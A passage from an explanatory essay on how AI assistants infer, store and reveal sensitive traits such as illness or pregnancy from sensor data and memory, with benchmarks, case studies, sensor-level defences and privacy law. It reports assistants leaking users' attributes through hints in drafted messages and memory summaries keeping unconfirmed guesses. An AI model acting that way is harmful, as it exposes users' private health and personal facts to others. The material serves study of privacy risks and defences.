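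Newer tests are closer to what assistants do. *Capable but Careless* (2026) examines agents that operate a computer, and *MPCI-Bench* includes images as well as text. In ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and CIMemories, however, the sensitive fact is already written down, and the only question is whether the model shares it. With telemetry, the model must first detect that the data reveals something sensitive. A model that would never tell a travel agent "this customer has kidney failure" might still send the agent a calendar that shows three mornings a week at the same clinic.

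## Whether a model should decline inferences the user did not request

An assistant with access to a dialysis patient's location history can avoid inferring that the patient has kidney failure, or it can make the inference but not store it in memory, not mention it, or not let it affect what it does. A developer can require one of these forms of restraint without requiring the others. If the patient asks for holiday towns that offer dialysis, the assistant needs the inference, so the dispute is about whether it should hold back when the patient asks for something else.

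### Forming the inference

A system can't leak a conclusion it never draws, and nobody can steal it. This restraint is easy when software works in separate steps. A developer could save money by leaving out the step in which SensorPersona infers traits such as "has kidney failure", or by limiting that step to habits. Developers also don't have to create a formula for inferring pregnancy from watch data.

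A general language model is harder to restrain because it can pick up personal attributes while doing something else. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained simple classifiers that could estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from an open Meta chatbot's internal activity during a conversation. The classifiers' success shows only that the information was present, not that the chatbot had concluded anything. But altering the activity that corresponded to an attribute also changed the chatbot's answers, so the information could at least influence them.

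The experiment used chats, but a model that reads a calendar to find a free afternoon must also process any clinic visits listed there. No instruction can guarantee that those visits won't affect the model's internal state. It may therefore seem that the most anyone can require is that the model say nothing about them.

A developer can go somewhat further and require that the attribute not affect an answer that doesn't need it. The developer can test this without looking inside the model by running the same request with and without the clinic visits and comparing the answers. The attribute is unlikely to have no effect at all. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fairoze and colleagues in which an attacker studies a model's replies to known secrets, then uses the patterns to reconstruct other secrets from replies that look harmless. Still, a large difference between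 the answers would show that the model was using the illness.

Banning all sensitive inferences would also make a model worse at protecting privacy. For example, a model sending a user's calendar to a travel agent has to recognise what clinic visits reveal in order to leave them out. It makes more sense to let a model make sensitive inferences during a task, but forbid it from searching months of sensor data for illnesses nobody asked about.

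### Storing the inference

Storing an inference gives it more time to do harm. A hacker can copy it, a partner can read it, and it can become outdated, as "has kidney failure" might after a transplant. Storage is also the easiest stage to control, because ordinary software can filter what is saved.

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes such a control. By default, Claude's memory leaves out health, race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. Users can choose to include them, and Claude then notifies them each time it saves something sensitive. Even then, it does not store government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. One drawback of the default, in Anthropic's example, is that a user with a gluten allergy has to mention it again whenever they want recipes.

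A rule about topics works less well when a clue seems unrelated to the topic it reveals. "Unavailable on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings" is a fact about someone's schedule, but in a later conversation a model could infer from it that the person is on dialysis.

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) studied how such clues build up. A language model played 300 invented users, each with 24 attributes taken from a US census survey, through 80 conversations with an assistant. After each conversation, the assistant's model wrote a summary. The researchers then measured how many attributes a model could infer from all the summaries together.

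Letting the assistant consult its summaries during conversations improved its answers, but in the later sessions the summaries also revealed more about the user than those of an assistant without memory. In one example, a user mentioned changing shifts, and in a later session the assistant assumed the user did shift work. The user confirmed this and added a detail, which went into the next summary. More than a third of the assistant's responses carried something forward from an earlier session in this way. The summaries also included the assistant's guesses when users did not correct them, even though the instructions were to record only what the user had said.

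Users had no good way to avoid revealing information, because correcting a wrong guess disclosed the right answer and refusing to discuss a subject also gave the model a clue. Simulated users without health insurance refused to discuss insurance more often than those who had it, and after a refusal the model's next guess shifted towards "not covered". Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, though the results of a pilot with eight people were consistent with them.

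Storing nothing also has a drawback. If a user explains that the ultrasound in their calendar was for their sister-in-law, an assistant that keeps no record of the correction may repeat the mistake next month. A note such as "don't raise health unless asked" would prevent this without recording whose pregnancy it was.

### Stating it, or giving it away

Kaneko and colleagues found that a short instruction telling the assistant not to state or presuppose users' attributes reduced leakage to about the level without memory, while keeping most of the improvement that memory made to the answers. Filtering what users said or what the system stored lost much of that improvement.

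That experiment concerned conversations with the user, but an assistant can also reveal a sensitive fact while helping the user write to other people. Huang and colleagues tested this. They invented ten people, gave each a memory of 27 ordinary statements, and added three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Islam or financial distress. The assistant then answered a routine message, such as one about a conference hotel or a company dinner. Another language model read the reply and offered up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes.

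The researchers scored only tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records. They also subtracted how often the second model named the attribute without those records, so the "guessed" figures below are a form of advantage over guessing. The privacy instruction was not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

| Model | Stated outright | Guessed | Stated outright, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
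|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

A recipient can easily guess something that the message states, so the "guessed" columns include most of the cases in the "stated" columns. But with the instruction, three of the models almost never stated the attribute, and nearly all the remaining guesses came from hints. In one example, the assistant asked a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. Hints of pregnancy included requests for pasteurised food, non-alcoholic drinks and a seat near the toilets.

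Part of the gap between stating and hinting comes from how the researchers counted. A reply stated diabetes only if it contained a word from a short list, such as "diabetic" or "T1D". Replies that mentioned insulin on board or observing Shabbat counted as hints, although most readers would think either one gave the attribute away. Some hints were therefore more obvious than the term suggests. Classifying them as hints doesn't make them less harmful, and a test that searched only for the listed words would have missed them all.

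The figures overstate the risk from a single message. The assistant wrote five replies for each case, and the researchers counted a leak if any of the five gave the attribute away. For GPT-6.1 Sol with the privacy instruction, the rate for one reply could be between about 6% and 25%, depending on whether the leaks were scattered or concentrated in certain cases. The researchers had also told the second model to look for private attributes, and hotel clerks don't usually look for them. But a company could give the same instruction to software that reads all its incoming mail.

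Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer didn't solve the problem. With the privacy instruction, recipients guessed the attribute in 29.4% of cases at low reasoning effort, 25.2% at medium and 28.6% at high.

Most of the sensitive records named the attribute, so the assistant was largely working with stored facts. A further test, closer to telemetry, removed the attribute names and left only the evidence, such as a tax record listing insulin and glucose monitors. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate with the privacy instruction was 25.3%, nearly identical to its earlier rate. Deleting a diagnosis from a memory file evidently does little if the clues remain. Still, insulin in a tax record is a much plainer clue than a phone lying still near a clinic, which a model might well miss.

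Restraint seemed to reduce usefulness very little in this experiment. GPT-6.1 Sol met all the necessary requirements in 95.1% of cases without the privacy instruction and 94.8% with it. But the score covered only requirements that the memory stated and the task needed, so it wouldn't fall if the model failed to request a refrigerator that a diabetic traveller would have liked. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication, and getting the user's approval if a message could still reveal something. Frequent requests for approval would be annoying, but users can answer each one in seconds, and they can't take back an email once it is sent.

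### Acting on it

An assistant can also act on an inference without telling anyone, by changing which hotels, products or job advertisements it chooses. Acting on a wrong inference can do more harm than stating it, and the user may not notice. But an assistant that holds back will sometimes be less helpful, for example by not looking for a hotel near a dialysis unit for a patient who forgot to ask.

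Developers can require an assistant to confirm an uncertain assumption before acting on it, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. When an inference is sensitive, the question itself can reveal it, particularly if it appears on a shared calendar. An assistant that has inferred that a traveler needs dialysis can avoid this by asking, "Do you need anything near the hotel?", which lets the patient decide whether to mention it.

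Using an inference without mentioning it can be the worst option for the user, even if it seems tactful. Suppose an assistant wrongly infers that someone is depressed and stops showing them demanding jobs. Unless it tells them, they can't correct the mistake and never find out which jobs they missed. An assistant should therefore let an inference change its help in important ways only if it would be willing to tell the user about it. A gentler tone towards someone who seems upset is a reasonable exception, since a wrong guess does little harm.

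### What developers require, and what they have measured

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's email, photos and other Google data. Gemini "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health", but will discuss such data if the user asks. This rule mainly covers forming and stating inferences, though the wording doesn't make clear whether Gemini should avoid drawing a sensitive conclusion or just avoid mentioning it. Google also trains its models on some of the inferences that Gemini uses to answer people, so an inference can be used beyond the conversation that produced it.

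The same document acknowledges that Gemini may infer that a user likes heavy metal because they bought concert tickets for a brother, or suggest an anniversary dinner after a divorce. Users can correct it, but it sometimes overlooks corrections. Google does not report how often these errors occur, or how often Gemini succeeds in avoiding assumptions about health.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, with a section on memories and other context. According to KIberblick, the section says a model should not use or mention context merely because it is available, and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is outdated, misread or wrong for the audience. The model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and explain accurately how it used context if asked. The Model Spec names contextual integrity as a requirement.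 In its example, a user once told the model about her pregnancy, and the model must leave this out of a draft to her colleagues.

That example is easy because hardly anybody would defend announcing the pregnancy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what to do in difficult cases. InferPriv's pregnancy hints are a better test. A draft that asks for pasteurised cheese at the team dinner without mentioning the pregnancy would comply with OpenAI's example as written but still reveal it to the colleagues.

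OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, says the company does not "process sensitive Personal Data for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". This rules out using a medical record to infer something else about a person, but it doesn't clearly rule out inferring an illness from ordinary data, such as location or step counts. The policy describes what the company does with data, not what a model may say to a user.

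OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited customers from profiling people to infer sensitive attributes, and from inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons.

All of these documents describe intended behavior. The 2025 and 2026 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* both acknowledge that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* contains a similar warning. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that compliance with OpenAI's document rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These are averages over every kind of rule, including style and honesty, so a model could score 87% and still handle private inferences badly. InferPriv measures this more directly for models from all three companies.

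Refusal rates are a poor measure of whether models hold back inferences nobody requested, because they cover only requested ones. In the Reddit study by Staab and colleagues, Google's PaLM 2 refused about a tenth of the requests to profile a user, and the other companies' models refused hardly any. Some of PaLM 2's refusals were probably due to subjects in the comments, such as domestic violence, rather than to privacy. The study didn't use telemetry, and neither did HearSay, in which OpenAI's audio model refused all questions about weight. Models might refuse less often when asked to find patterns in a spreadsheet of timestamps, because that looks more like data analysis than prying.

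### Arguments for silence and for speaking up

The simplest argument for withholding an inference is that the user didn't ask for it, but the lack of a request is weak evidence of what they want. Someone who asks for a chart of their sleep hasn't invited comments on their marriage, and people in the ChatGPT study by Monteiro and colleagues disliked intrusive inferences more when they came as a surprise. But people can't ask about a danger they don't know exists, such as a gas leak, and most would want to be told.

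Some people also prefer not to know. Many people who have a parent with Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, choose not to take the test that would tell them whether they will develop it. An assistant that announced a risk score for such a disease would take this choice away. Asking at the time doesn't solve the problem, because a question like "Would you like to hear about a possible brain disease?" already reveals the finding. The user has to choose in general terms, before the system has found anything.

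Shared screens and speakers raise a more practical concern. An inference the user would welcome in private can do harm on a kitchen display or in a car full of colleagues. This concern is about where and when to speak, and an assistant could often wait until the user is alone with their phone. But it can't always tell when the user is alone, and a controlling partner may read the phone too.

The risk of error is usually a reason for a model not to share inferences the user didn't request, because a model that checks healthy people for rare conditions will mostly raise false alarms. But if the system is going to use an inference anyway, the risk of error is a reason to tell the user, who can correct it. For example, a user who sees "you seem to own a horse" can reply that the horse is their daughter's.

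People who favour volunteering these inferences point out that some illnesses are treatable if doctors find them early, and that a good assistant notices things its user has missed. They also argue that it is paternalistic to decide that an adult can't cope with information about their own body. This objection is especially strong if the developer keeps the inference, because the company then knows something about the user that the user does not. It is weaker when the inference is very uncertain, since a doctor who doesn't mention remote possibilities isn't being paternalistic.

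In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the 2026 Model Spec tells the model to raise considerations a user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Applied to inferences, this would favour telling people what the data shows and letting them decide what to do about it.

### An irregular heartbeat

Suppose a user asks for a chart of their sleep, and the assistant detects an irregular pulse on four of the past seven nights. This can be a sign of atrial fibrillation, a treatable heart rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. The user may feel nothing, and a doctor can check for it with a short, painless test.

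The case for speaking is strong here, even though the warning may well be wrong. A false alarm would mean some worry and an appointment for the user, while silence could lead to a stroke. The assistant should describe the irregular pulse and suggest a check, without saying "you have atrial fibrillation". The description is useful even if the cause is harmless or the watch strap was loose. Google's rule against proactive assumptions about health would allow this if reporting a measurement doesn't count as making an assumption, but a model trained to avoid the whole subject would not mention the pulse.

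Many watches have irregular rhythm alerts, which their makers have tested. A general language model's reading of the same numbers usually hasn't been tested for this, so the assistant could also suggest turning on the watch's alert.

If an assistant warned users based on a Parkinson's score from a week of wrist movements, false warnings would far outnumber correct ones. The condition also develops over years, so a few days' delay matters little. An assistant should not mention the score unless the user has chosen to receive such warnings.

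### A pregnancy

Apple's foundation model can detect pregnancy fairly well from watch data. Suppose an assistant infers from such data that a user is pregnant when she has only asked for a running plan. If she already knows, mentioning it tells her nothing new, and the message may appear on a screen that her mother can see. If she doesn't know, a home test is cheap and far more reliable. She may also have just had a miscarriage, which an assistant working from last month's data could easily miss.

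Telling a user that she may be pregnant could prevent serious harm, because alcohol and some medicines can harm a fetus before the woman knows she is pregnant. But an assistant can usually protect her without inferring anything. If she asks about isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, it should give her the same warning it gives anyone who could become pregnant. It can likewise include in every running plan the symptoms that mean a runner should stop and see a doctor. General warnings also reach pregnant users whose pregnancies the assistant would have missed.

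The assistant should not volunteer a guess about whether a user is pregnant, store it or base recommendations on it. If she asks whether her temperature and heart rate suggest that she is pregnant, it should answer honestly and recommend a test. If the developer leaves the inference out of the persona, she also won't have to correct it later.

### A partner's location log

A rule against unrequested inferences has to protect bystanders as well as users, but it doesn't cover inferences that a user requests about someone else, which can also be harmful. Suppose a man uploads six months of his wife's location history and asks where she spends her Tuesday evenings. The rule wouldn't stop the assistant from answering, because he requested the inference, even though his wife didn't and may not know that he has the file.

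A correct answer could expose an affair, a support group or a solicitor she is seeing about a divorce. If he is violent, he could use it to find her. A wrong answer could be just as dangerous, because he might attack her over a lover who doesn't exist. The possible benefit to him is much smaller, since he can ask her. The assistant should decline to analyse where she goes, and do so before running any code, because even a half-finished table of addresses would be useful to him.

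Refusing every request about somebody else's location would also fail people in danger. A woman who has left an abusive husband might have a location log from a shared family account and want to know whether he has been near her new flat. He might make a similar request to find her, and the assistant can't verify either story. Without profiling the husband, it could still help her check her phone and car for trackers, remove her devices from the account and contact a domestic abuse organisation. This help doesn't fully answer her question, which is a drawback of refusing to analyse the log.

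The issue can also arise from the same log when nobody has asked for the inference. If the couple share locations so that one of them can collect the children, the assistant can work out who is closer to the school at three o'clock without mentioning that the wife has visited the same clinic every week since March.

### An employer's request about staff

A delivery company asks an assistant to analyse data from its vans. Some questions are reasonable, such as which routes leave drivers too little time to rest or which vans need new brakes. Others are about the drivers themselves, since the data might suggest who is ill, pregnant or has started stopping at a competitor's depot, perhaps for interviews. The drivers can't easily refuse to carry the sensors, and they can lose their jobs because of the answers.

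An assistant should decline to infer whether a named driver is ill or pregnant, even if a manager says they want to offer support. The manager can offer support to all staff and let drivers come forward. Employment and data protection law may also forbid the analysis, depending on the country.

A manager is more likely to ask for a ranking of drivers by expected absence next quarter than to put the question so bluntly. A model could produce that ranking without mentioning health, by using shorter walks and more frequent stops as signs of illness. This is another form of the InferPriv problem, because a check for sensitive words would not flag the ranking. The model has to consider what would put a driver near the top of the list.

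Group figures are safer, but only if the groups are large. A finding that night drivers take 20% more breaks than day drivers may help the company fix a rota. But if there are only two night drivers, and everyone knows that one of them has just come back from surgery, the same finding mostly describes the other driver and can reveal a bladder problem.

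## Limiting what sensor data can reveal

A model can't draw conclusions from readings it never receives, so engineers can prevent some inferences without relying on the model to hold back. They can keep a sensor off, take fewer readings, make them less precise, or keep them on the device. Each of these makes an app somewhat less useful, because the details that reveal an illness are often the same ones the app needs to count steps or detect a fall.

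### Not collecting the data

The surest defence is to leave the sensor off, since nobody can steal or reinterpret a reading that was never taken. Google already advises Android developers to switch off sensors they don't need, though its reason is battery life. If the user doesn't use an app built for Android 12 or later for a few months, the system also withdraws the app's permissions and hibernates it, according to Android's *Behavior changes*. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, goes further and lets users deny an app access to the motion sensors.

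This defence fails when another sensor can supply the same information. If someone refuses to share their location, the gyroscope may still reveal their route. Missing data can also be informative. If a dialysis patient turns their phone off from seven to eleven every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the gaps in the record still reveal the treatment schedule, though not the clinic.

### Sampling less often

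Apps built for Android 12 or later can read motion sensors at most 200 times a second unless they declare a special permission, according to Android's developer documentation. One risk at higher rates is that the accelerometer picks up speech played through the phone's loudspeaker, because the sound shakes the case slightly and the sensor records the vibration.

Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Profiling to Parameterization*, tested how much speech an app could recover this way. They trained their system, LeakForge, entirely on simulated vibrations, then tried it on six phones. On average, it recovered 46.3% of the words in spoken sentences, ranging from 24.2% on a Pixel 9 to 67.7% on a Mi 11 Youth. The average was 38.1% before GPT-5.4 turned garbled letters into likely words. The phones lay on a desk at full volume, and turning the volume down cut the average to as little as 11.2%.

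The cap has two weaknesses. An app can get the special permission by listing it in its own code, without the user seeing a prompt. Apps can also exceed the cap by accident. Android's *Sensor stack* explains that if two apps use the same sensor, both receive readings at the faster app's rate. Ji and colleagues found that this applies even to apps without the permission, and Google has acknowledged the problem.

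Android could enforce the limit separately for each app, but discarding the extra readings would not be enough. At 200 readings a second, a vibration of 230 cycles a second looks like one of 30, so traces of speech would remain in the data at lower frequencies. The system would have to filter out the fast vibrations before discarding any readings. LeakForge's results come from readings taken roughly 400 to 500 times a second, so they don't show how much speech an app could recover under an effective limit.

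Other inferences need far fewer readings. In *Sensor Privacy as a Spectrum* (2026), Paul, Bovero and colleagues recorded eleven people doing seven activities, such as walking, climbing stairs and lying down. A program identified the activity 97.3% of the time from 50 accelerometer readings a second, and 95.2% of the time from five. *PinMe* (2018), a method for tracking phones without GPS, followed cars almost as accurately when it had only one reading every ten seconds. It failed only when readings were more than about 50 seconds apart, because it then missed the turns.

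| Inference | Readings per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Words played through the loudspeaker | About 400 to 500 | 24% to 68% of words, depending on the phone |
| Activity, from the accelerometer | 5 | 95% correct |
| Route of a car | 0.1 | Slightly less accurate than at higher rates |

The 200-reading cap therefore has no effect on the second and third rows. A cap low enough to hide a car's route would disable fitness trackers and fall detectors, which, as *PinMe* points out, need more than one reading every ten seconds. *PinMe* suggests letting the maximum rate depend on what the user is doing. For example, a phone could allow fast readings during a run and slow ones in a car, but it would first have to infer which the user was doing.

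### Rounding and random noise

Software can also blur the readings before an app receives them. Seyedkazemi, who used a phone's light sensor to infer what was on a nearby laptop's screen, tested rounding the readings, averaging neighbouring ones and adding random noise. These cut the attack's accuracy from up to 80% to below 30%, while accuracy on legitimate tasks fell by only about 3%.

A phone's light sensor can be made less precise and still be useful, because the phone needs only a rough idea of the room's brightness to adjust its screen, whereas the attack depends on small flickers. A watch that monitors a patient's tremor can't discard the detail that reveals the illness, because the patient wants that same detail measured.

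Noise also protects a single reading much better than a repeated one. Suppose a phone adds a random error of about 200 metres to each location it reports. A single report then no longer identifies a building. But a phone that reports hourly sends about 240 locations a month from beside its sleeping owner, and averaging them cancels most of the error. The average is off by only about 13 metres (200 divided by the square root of 240).

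Rounding avoids this problem, because a home always falls in the same square of the map however often the phone reports it. But the sequence of squares a person visits remains distinctive. In the study of 1.5 million people's phone records, coarser locations made people only slightly harder to single out.

### Differential privacy and repeated habits

*Differential privacy* is a way to state exactly how much protection random noise gives. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs D and D′ that differ in one protected item, and any set of outputs S,

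Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under ε-differential privacy, changing the protected item can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The protected item can be one reading or a person's entire history, and this choice greatly affects how much privacy the person gets.

Suppose each phone reports every morning whether it is at a dialysis clinic, but is programmed to give the wrong answer 25% of the time. A "yes" is three times as likely from a phone at a clinic (75%) as from one elsewhere (25%), so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If 1% of phones are at a clinic, a "yes" raises the chance that a particular phone is at one to only about 3%. Yet with reports from 100,000 phones, a health authority could correct for the false answers and estimate the share of phones at a clinic to within about half a percentage point.

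The protection fails if the phone adds fresh noise every time. Over 12 weeks of Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, it reports 36 times. A patient's phone will report "yes" about 27 times, and the phone of someone who never visits a clinic about 9 times. Each "yes" triples the odds that the owner visits a clinic and each "no" divides them by three, so 27 "yes" reports and 9 "no" reports multiply the odds by 3^18, or about 387 million, which turns a 1% suspicion into near certainty. Each report still has an ε of 1.1, but all 36 together have an ε of about 40, which is practically no guarantee.

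Engineers could protect the whole 12 weeks as a single item and keep the total ε at 1.1. Each of the 36 reports would then get 1/36 of that total, and the phone would send the true answer 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Alternatively, the phone could randomize its answer once and repeat it. This stops an observer from averaging the noise away, but the answer becomes outdated if the owner's routine changes, and each new answer gives the observer more evidence.

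Differential privacy suits statistics about crowds much better than services for one person. A health authority doesn't need to know which phones belong to patients, but an assistant that plans a holiday around dialysis needs to know that its user is a patient. Paul and colleagues similarly argue that adding noise to movement data can't hide the regular rhythm of walking without making the data less useful.

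### Filters that learn what to hide

A fitness app needs to know that someone is running but not who they are. Some researchers therefore train a neural network to rewrite the readings so that the activity remains recognisable and the person does not. During training, one program tries to recognise the activity in the rewritten data and another tries to recognise the person. The network learns to minimise

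loss = activity error − λ × identity error

The minus sign rewards the first program when the second fails to identify the person. The number λ sets how much accuracy in recognizing activities the first program should give up to hide the person's identity.

PrivDiffuser, a recent filter that Paul and colleagues cite, uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Seyedkazemi used a simpler method, adding noise, on motion recordings that were made for research on falls but also revealed who was moving. Adding noise to chosen features of the data, or to the raw readings, made people harder to identify and largely preserved activity recognition.

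The identity program's failure shows only that the filter fooled that program. An attacker can run labelled recordings through the same filter and train a new program on the output. If the filter gives everyone the same stride length, a program that relied on stride length will fail, but a new one might learn to recognise people by how they slow down before a turn. Retraining is useless only if the filtered data contains almost no information about the person, and a failed attack can't prove that. A fair test therefore has to let the attacker retrain, preferably with a different type of network from the one the filter was trained against.

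A filter also removes only the information its designers thought to remove. One that hides identity may leave a Parkinson's tremor intact. Designers could add a term to the formula for every illness, but each term would remove more of the movement data, and a general language model might still infer something that wasn't on the list.

### Sending only an answer

A device can process its readings and send out only a result, such as a step count or a fall alert. This removes far more detail than blurring does. Paul and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which a chip in each motion sensor reduced the readings to a stream of ones and zeros, meaning "shaking" or "not shaking". They compared this with sending the readings themselves from one or two sensors, and measured leakage by how much better than guessing an attacker did.

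They also varied what the attacker knew. The attacker received pieces of about a second each, in random order in one version and in their original order in the other.

| Data sent | Activity identified, random order | Activity identified, original order |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking or not shaking | 35.3% | 67.2% |
| Gyroscope | 51.6% | 87.6% |
| Accelerometer | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Accelerometer and gyroscope | 65.3% | 98.5% |

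Random guessing among seven equally common activities would be right 14.3% of the time. Identifying one of them for certain takes 2.81 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 7), and the shuffled ones and zeros supplied only 0.7 to 0.8 bits. Restoring the order helped so much because walking produces a regular pattern of ones, while sitting produces long runs of zeros. The ordered ones and zeros revealed slightly more than the shuffled full data from both sensors.

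When the attacker's program also had the sensor's position on the body and the wearer's measurements, its accuracy with the ones and zeros fell from 67.2% to 56.1%. A competent attacker could ignore useless information, so this drop probably reflects how little data eleven people provide, and it doesn't show that the extra information is harmless.

The ones and zeros reveal less than the full sensor data, but they had an unexpected drawback: an attacker can exploit them without any recordings from the same kind of device. A program trained on data from one part of the body worked almost as well on the others (66.4%, compared with 67.6% on the same part), whereas accuracy with both full sensors fell from 98.1% on the same part to 77.9% on the others. Programs trained on a public dataset from other people's phones still identified about 60% of activities from the ones and zeros.

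How much an attacker can learn from an answer also depends on what they want to know. In another dataset, the ones and zeros from a wrist sensor correctly identified which of 21 gestures the wearer made only 26.2% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the full data from both sensors. The ones and zeros would reveal much more about whether the wearer was walking than about what the wearer was drawing in the air.

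Paul and colleagues also warn that attackers could use richer data, such as video, to learn how to interpret motion readings. Training a model on matched motion and body-tracking data raised its accuracy on motion data alone from 55.2% to 67.9%. The warning is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly because most of the gain didn't depend on correct matching. Training on mismatched pairs still raised accuracy to 65.0%.

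The practical advice is more convincing. It is to send summaries that cover short periods of varying length, which breaks up the rhythm. Longer summaries would hide more. For example, a daily step total doesn't show when someone climbed the stairs. But a daily summary would arrive too late for a fall alarm, and step counts collected over a week can still help a model infer heart failure.

### Processing on the device

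If a phone or home computer runs the model itself, the readings don't have to go to a company's server. The company then can't sell them or lose them in a breach. But a household computer can run only a fairly small model.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes HomeLLaMA, an assistant built to reduce this disadvantage. It controls lights, heating and other devices using a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that runs at home. The researchers used GPT-4 to produce about 14,000 training examples that matched commands such as "let the party begin" to suitable devices. After training, the small model chose devices about as well as an assistant based on GPT-3.5, but not as well as those based on GPT-4.

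If the user rejects HomeLLaMA's plan, the system can query GPT-4 with the user's permission. A component called PrivShield first removes names and other personal details from the command and rewords it. The local model then generates unrelated commands as decoys, and PrivShield shuffles them with the real one and sends them all to GPT-4. PrivShield keeps only the answer to the real command. The user's profile and device list stay in the home. Someone who picked a command at random would have a one in five chance of finding the real one among 4 decoys, and a one in twenty chance among 19.

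The researchers tested PrivShield by asking GPT-4 to pick out the real commands from the decoys. It succeeded much less often than the 100% it would achieve without decoys, and adding decoys or using a stronger local model made the task harder. Giving GPT-4 more rounds to study didn't help. However, the test commands came from a general collection, not from one household, so there was no routine to discover. Someone who dims the bedroom lights every night would send similar commands repeatedly while the decoys kept changing, so PrivShield may have the same weakness as fresh noise on a repeated reading. Decoys also can't hide the time of a request, which suggests that somebody is home and awake.

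HomeLLaMA's better protection is that it sends fewer requests to the cloud over time. Ten people used it for 50 conversations each over 25 days, and by the end they rarely needed GPT-4, so the cloud company learned less about them. The requests fell because the local model had learned their preferences. After each conversation, it recorded the topic, the user's preference, the command and the plan they accepted, and merged this with similar entries.

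On-device processing keeps sensor data from outsiders, but it doesn't stop the assistant from making its own inferences. If an assistant wrongly concludes that a nurse has kidney failure, storing that conclusion on her phone doesn't correct it. Her partner can still read it there, and the assistant can still reveal it in a message to a hotel. A local assistant therefore needs to be as careful about what it stores and says as one in the cloud.

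In a shared home, one resident's habits could shape the assistant's plans for another. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant could recognise each person's voice and keep separate profiles. This would prevent the problem, but the assistant would have to identify everyone who spoke to it, including children and guests.

### Removing names

Companies often remove names from data before they analyse or share it. This stops people from searching the data by name, but it does little to stop a model from inferring things about a person from patterns. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to cool the living room and turn on the television at nine, then to check the locks and prepare the bedroom at ten. Neither request contains a name, but together they suggest when the user watches television and goes to bed.

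Sensor readings usually contain no names, but a model can infer kidney failure from visits to a dialysis clinic without knowing who made them. An insurer could use that inference without a name if it can match the phone's advertising ID to a customer.

The name may also be easy to recover, because public records may show who lives where the phone is at night. Replacing the name with a random number doesn't help if the number stays the same for months, because it still links the whole pattern. Changing the number daily would break up the pattern, but two days' records that start and end at the same house are easy to rejoin.

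To keep a model from inferring that a patient has kidney failure, a company would have to remove the dialysis clinic's location or the regular times of the visits from the data. An assistant using the remaining data couldn't remind the patient when to leave for the clinic.

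## How the law treats inferred data

Legislators wrote most privacy laws for collected data, and these laws fit inferred data badly. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), the American law professor Daniel Solove describes two problems. The first is that people consent too early. They agree to a notice that lists the data a company collects, but the company can later infer facts the notice didn't list. The second is that many laws have stricter rules for data about health or religion than for data about shopping or location. Once software can infer an illness from shopping data, it is hard to say which data needs the stricter rules.

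Solove's main example is the American retailer Target, which identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins, as the New York Times reported in 2012. Shoppers thought they were revealing only that they had bought lotion, and no legislator would have listed cotton balls as sensitive data.

Some of Solove's other evidence is weaker than it looks. The essay reports that researchers correctly identified people's race from Facebook likes 95% of the time and their political party 85% of the time. In the original study, by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), these figures are AUROCs, which measure how often a model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. They are not the percentage of users the model labelled correctly.

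The legal argument doesn't depend on those figures, but it is slightly too broad. A notice can name an inference in advance, and Target could have written such a notice because it had set out to find pregnant customers. Consent is also only one of several grounds on which a company can process ordinary personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, although Solove describes the law as requiring people to opt in. The argument is strongest for general language models, because their developers can't list inferences that nobody planned.

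Refusing consent doesn't solve the problem either. Solow-Niederman (2022) points out in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* that companies can combine many people's data in a model. For example, a company can train a model on other people's purchases to recognize what pregnant customers buy, then use it to infer whether a shopper is pregnant, even if she never agreed to the training.

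### Indirect evidence under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It covers health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone, but not income.

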